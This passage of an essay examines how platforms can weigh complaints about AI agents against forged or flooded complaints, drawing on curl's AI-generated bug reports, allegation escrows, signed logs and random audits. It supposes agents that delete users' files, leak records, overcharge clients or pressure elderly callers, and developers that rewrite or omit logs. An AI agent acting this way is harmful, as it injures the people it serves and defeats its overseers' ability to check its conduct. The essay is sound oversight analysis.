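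The third flood hit curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on as many as 30 billion devices and services. Its small team used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for reports of security flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, about what happened when people began asking chatbots to find flaws. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain, and included fabricated output from a debugging tool as evidence.

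The team asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The team also tried bans, but anyone could evade them by opening a new account the next day. In early 2026, it stopped paying for reports.

Then the reports improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the share before AI. The team found these reports harder to manage than the junk because it couldn't dismiss them. It closed its intake for all of July, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). In October it was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October.

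False identities seem to have played only a small part in curl's troubles. Most of the reports apparently came from separate people using similar tools, so limiting each person to one account would probably have made little difference. If AI agents start reporting one another's faults, a platform could likewise receive more true complaints than it can handle, even if no one is attacking it.

### Waiting for several accusers

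One way to protect both complainants and the accused is an "allegation escrow", which Ayres and Unkovic proposed for sexual harassment. A victim gives the complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret and passes it to the authorities only if a set number of others accuse the same person of harassment.

An escrow addresses two problems with public accusations. The first accuser bears most of the retaliation, so victims may all wait for somebody else to go first. Once an accusation is public, others may copy it. With an escrow, nobody has to go first alone, and later accusers don't know that an earlier accusation exists. If three clients separately report that an agent added the same hidden charge, their agreement is therefore much better evidence than three public posts would be. Ayres and Unkovic make this argument on the condition that the accusers aren't colluding. A Sybil attacker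 breaks that condition by writing all three complaints.

Project Callisto, an allegation escrow for American universities, released an accusation once a second person named the same offender. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, report that survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't. The comparison probably overstates the site's effect, because people who look for a reporting site are already more inclined to report.

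Callisto relied on a single intermediary, which a powerful offender might bribe or pressure. Arun and colleagues divide that role among several organisations. Each holds a random-looking share of every complaint, and no group smaller than a majority can read one early. Each accuser also chooses the minimum number of complaints, including their own, that must be revealed together. If three people choose two, three and five, the system reveals nothing. If a fourth then joins and chooses three, the system reveals every complaint except that of the person who chose five. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) describes WhoToo, a similar system in which the same threshold applies to everyone.

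Anyone who can pose as several people can abuse these thresholds in two ways. A rival can supply all the accusers needed to trigger a case against an innocent agent. The accused can also file fake complaints against itself, so that a real victim's complaint comes out of escrow before enough real victims have joined. Suppose an employee accuses a company's agent of hiding safety failures and asks for the complaint to stay in escrow until there are 50 accusers. If the company can add 49 accounts at ten cents each, it can spend $4.90 to release the complaint while the employee is still the only real accuser.

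Arun and colleagues call this second attack probing and accept that no escrow can rule it out. They defend against it by tying every complaint to a real identity that an employer, a university or some other authority has checked. The organisations can't see that identity at first, but when complaints match, the designated authority learns who made each of them, including the fake accusers. This deters people who fear prosecution or embarrassment. It is less likely to deter an attacker who pays strangers to file, since the authority will learn the strangers' names instead of the attacker's.

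A personhood credential with a service pseudonym would show that 50 accusers were different people, but it wouldn't let anyone identify those who had lied. The escrow therefore needs stronger identification than a rating site does, even though accusers have more reason than raters to stay anonymous.

*Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021) applies a complaint threshold to messages. The operator of an encrypted chat system can't read what people send, so it can't check a message that users consider fake. The proposed system, FACTS, tags each message and keeps an approximate tally of complaints about it. Users can complain anonymously. After each complaint, the user's software checks whether the tally has passed the threshold, and if so, it can send the message for an audit.

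If one party can complain many times under different names, the tally no longer measures how many people object. If identities are easy to create, an attacker could trigger an audit of any true but unwelcome message. FACTS would also need changes to work for AI agents, because it suits messages that people forward unaltered. A chatbot may word the same false claim differently for each user, so no single message would collect many complaints.

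Escrows seem most useful for employees, contractors and small suppliers who depend on the company they are accusing. Ayres and Unkovic think escrows work best where victims report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. They also want victims to keep the right to complain directly, because some complaints will never be matched. For example, if an agent leaks only one patient's records, an escrow that waits for a second victim will never release that patient's complaint.

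### Why counting accusers can backfire

Even if every accuser is a different real person, a rule that depends on how many accusers there are can make accusations less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows this with a model of someone who could commit several offences, each with its own witness. Witnesses may fear retaliation, and some want the accused punished regardless of what happened. An authority combines all the accusations and convicts if it is confident enough that at least one offence took place.

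Suppose a provider's agent could overcharge either of two clients, and a ban would cost the provider far more than it could gain by overcharging. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Overcharging both clients would create two honest accusers, so the provider overcharges at most one.
2. A client who has paid too much can infer that the other probably hasn't, and so expects little support. An accusation that nobody else backs is likely to fail and may bring retaliation, so the client often stays quiet.
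3. A client who has paid a fair price can infer that the other is more likely to have a real grievance. If this client dislikes the provider anyway, a false accusation now looks more likely to succeed.
4. Honest accusations therefore become rarer and false ones more common, until an accusation says little about what happened. The provider then has less reason to behave.

Pei and Strulovici prove that accusations can become almost uninformative in this way, and that offences become frequent. In the earlier example, each complaint multiplied the odds of a fault by ten, and three complaints raised its probability from 1% to 91%. If clients complained 30% of the time after an overcharge and 25% of the time without one, each complaint would multiply the odds by only 1.2, and three would raise the probability from 1% to 1.7%.

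A later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), finds that judging a defendant on whether at least one offence occurred lowers the maximum number of crimes but raises the expected frequency of crime. Its remedies include milder punishment and considering each offence separately. Milder punishment can deter offences because it weakens the provider's reason to ration them, and rationing leaves each victim isolated.

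The model describes a deliberate wrongdoer who knows the rule and can choose how many people to harm. It fits a provider that quietly overcharges one client at a time better than a faulty update that deletes a thousand users' files in an evening. In the second case, one victim's loss makes it more likely that others lost files too, so victims can expect support. The model includes no Sybil identities, so personhood credentials wouldn't fix the problem it describes.

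### Evidence that doesn't depend on who complains

A platform can check what the agent did instead of counting its accusers. The most direct way is to make the agent do it again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, asks everyone who reports a flaw in curl to include a "reproducer", ideally a self-contained program that the team can run to see the flaw. If the program works, it doesn't matter whether the reporter is a known expert, an anonymous account or one of forty accounts run by the same person.

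AI has made both fake reports and this kind of evidence easier to produce. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports now often include good reproducers, which used to be a difficult part of the work and now take "a prompt or two". The fabricated debugging output from 2025 could fool a reader for a while, but anyone who runs a reproducer can see right away whether it triggers the flaw.

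Agents are harder to test than curl because they don't always do the same thing twice. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a platform needs about 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the fault appears in one run in a thousand, the platform needs about 3,000. It also needs the version of the agent that the complainant used, which the provider may have changed since. Dangerous tasks have to be run using copies of files and fake payments.

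Reproducing a fault doesn't show that it matters. Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that AI tools find bizarre combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. A rival could similarly search for a strange prompt that makes an agent misbehave, then report the misbehavior as if it had come up in normal work. Staff would have to judge how likely ordinary users are to run into the problem.

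Logs can show what an agent did during the task a complaint is about. The agent's software can record each action with a hash of the previous entry and sign the record with a secret key. Changing an old entry then breaks the link to every later one. If someone complains that an agent deleted their files, they could give the task number and the platform could look up whether the agent deleted them, instead of asking how many other people say the same. A complaint about an invented task would have no matching record.

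Random audits can find harm without relying on complaints. If an agent causes harm in 1% of its tasks, checking 300 tasks chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. An attacker can't hide the result among forged complaints, and the audit covers harms that users haven't noticed or reported. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 checks to find with the same probability, so audits can't replace complaints about rare harms. Auditors also read users' work without their consent, unless the platform asks for it first.

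### Acting in steps and hearing the other side

A platform doesn't have to choose between suspending an agent and doing nothing. It can first stop the agent from deleting files without confirmation, then limit its access to sensitive data, and suspend it only after a check. A restriction is worthwhile if

odds of a fault × harm prevented > cost to an innocent provider

In the example with the forgery ceiling, complaints alone could raise the odds to at most 50 to 99. No number of complaints alone can therefore justify a restriction that costs an innocent provider more than about half the harm it would prevent. If a leak would do $100,000 of damage, complaints alone might justify a pause that costs the provider $1,000, but not a suspension that costs $60,000. For the suspension, the platform would need a log or a successful re-run. If Pei and Strulovici are right, small penalties should also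 keep accusations more informative. Each restriction needs an end date, or an attacker could renew it forever by sending new complaints.

curl now varies its procedure by severity. Since 26 October 2026, the team has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below the serious levels. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn about the smaller flaws slightly earlier, and says the change doesn't reduce the work per report, only spreads it over more people. For complaints about AI agents, publishing the details could also expose the complainant.

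The provider should have a chance to reply, because it may have a log that shows the agent never touched the file. The CFPB gives companies 15 days to answer a complaint, or 60 if they need longer, and they answered 99.6% of last year's complaints on time. But its figures suggest that it is risky to let the accused company decide which complaints are genuine. Complaints that companies return as suspected fraud don't appear in the CFPB's public database, and one credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. That bureau may receive more fraudulent complaints, or it may use the label more freely. The CFPB found that companies had been applying its categories in different ways.

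A reply can also put the complainant at risk, since the name of a lost file may be enough to identify its owner. The platform could check the details against the log and tell the provider only the type of fault and the version of the agent. That protects the complainant but makes it harder for an honest provider to defend itself.

### When there is no log, or the developer holds it

A signed log may still be incomplete, because the developer usually controls both the log and the signing key. The developer can leave out an action from the start, or rewrite the whole hash chain and sign it again. If the agent sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour and gives the user a signed receipt for each task, a log rewritten later would contradict those hashes and receipts.

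Omissions from a developer's logs are harder to catch, and the best check is usually a record kept by someone else, such as an email service's log of a message the agent sent or a bank's log of a payment it made. The platform could also treat a complaint as supported when the user has a valid receipt and the developer can't produce the matching log. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to lose its records. People who never used the agent, such as a patient whose records it leaked, won't have a receipt, so the platform would have to demand the log on weaker grounds.

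Some harms don't show up in any single log. A hiring agent might reject older applicants slightly more often than younger ones, even though each decision could look reasonable on its own. The platform could test for this by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for age. It wouldn't need complaints to run the test, although a complaint might suggest what to test.

In other cases no useful record exists. Suppose an AI sales agent phones elderly people and pressures them, and nobody records the calls. The phone company can confirm that the calls took place, but not what the agent said. A test call might not trigger the same behaviour, especially if the provider recognises the platform's number. The best evidence may then be similar accounts from several people who have never met. The platform therefore still has to count accusers, and it needs some form of Sybil resistance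 to check that they are different people. Staff could visit a few of them in person, which is slow but would expose invented complainants.

### Complaining to a public authority

In the European Union, Article 85 of the AI Act lets any natural or legal person with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 gives the same right (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). The complainant doesn't have to show a personal interest in the case, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

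An AI agent can't use this right, because it isn't a natural or legal person, but its principal can. Companies can also complain, so a business with ten subsidiaries could file ten complaints about a rival.

Article 85 sets no minimum number of complaints. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Filing many forged complaints is therefore fairly pointless, because one well-documented complaint can start an inquiry and volume alone doesn't require one. A flood of complaints could still use up the authority's time. Authorities can also obtain missing evidence in ways that private platforms mostly can't. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists powers to obtain providers' documentation, data sets and source code.

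California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, is narrower. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a coding agent deleted someone's files, that person would have to complain elsewhere. The law also requires large developers to give employees who work on such risks an anonymous internal channel, and protects those employees from retaliation. The developer can keep outsiders from flooding the channel by checking that users are employees, but this leaves the accused company running the channel.

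### Mistaking a real campaign for a fake one

Every defence against floods of complaints lets the accused argue that the complaints are fake. The dispute over the CFPB's figures shows how hard it can be to settle whether they are. The CFPB responded to the surge by requiring people who create online accounts to confirm an email address and a mobile number, and telling them to take disputes to the credit bureau first. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) that the new warnings will deter people with real grievances and that the volume of complaints reflects deep faults in credit reporting.

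The outcomes give the NCLC some support. The three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That would be surprising if most of the complaints were baseless. The figures aren't conclusive, because the bureaus defined relief differently, and a bureau might delete an accurate entry when that takes less work than defending it. The CFPB and the NCLC may both be right, since a credit repair firm can file complaints in bulk for people whose records contain errors.

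A platform would learn more from checking a random sample of complaints than from arguing about how they look. Suppose a thousand users send in the same template complaint, saying that a coding agent deleted their files. Staff check 20 of the complaints at random against the logs and find that all 20 are true. If half of the thousand were forged, the chance of this result would be about one in a million, and if a fifth were forged, about 1%. Finding 20 out of 20 true is therefore enough to rule out a mostly fake campaign, however similar the wording.

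The sample may also contain both real and forged complaints. Someone can add forgeries to a real campaign, and a provider could send clumsy fakes about its own agent so that the platform dismisses every complaint. If the FCC had rejected every comment because of the fraud, it would also have rejected about four million that the attorney general did not count as fake. If 12 of 20 sampled complaints match the logs and eight are invented, the agent has still deleted at least 12 people's files, and the platform has good reason to restrict it while investigating the rest.
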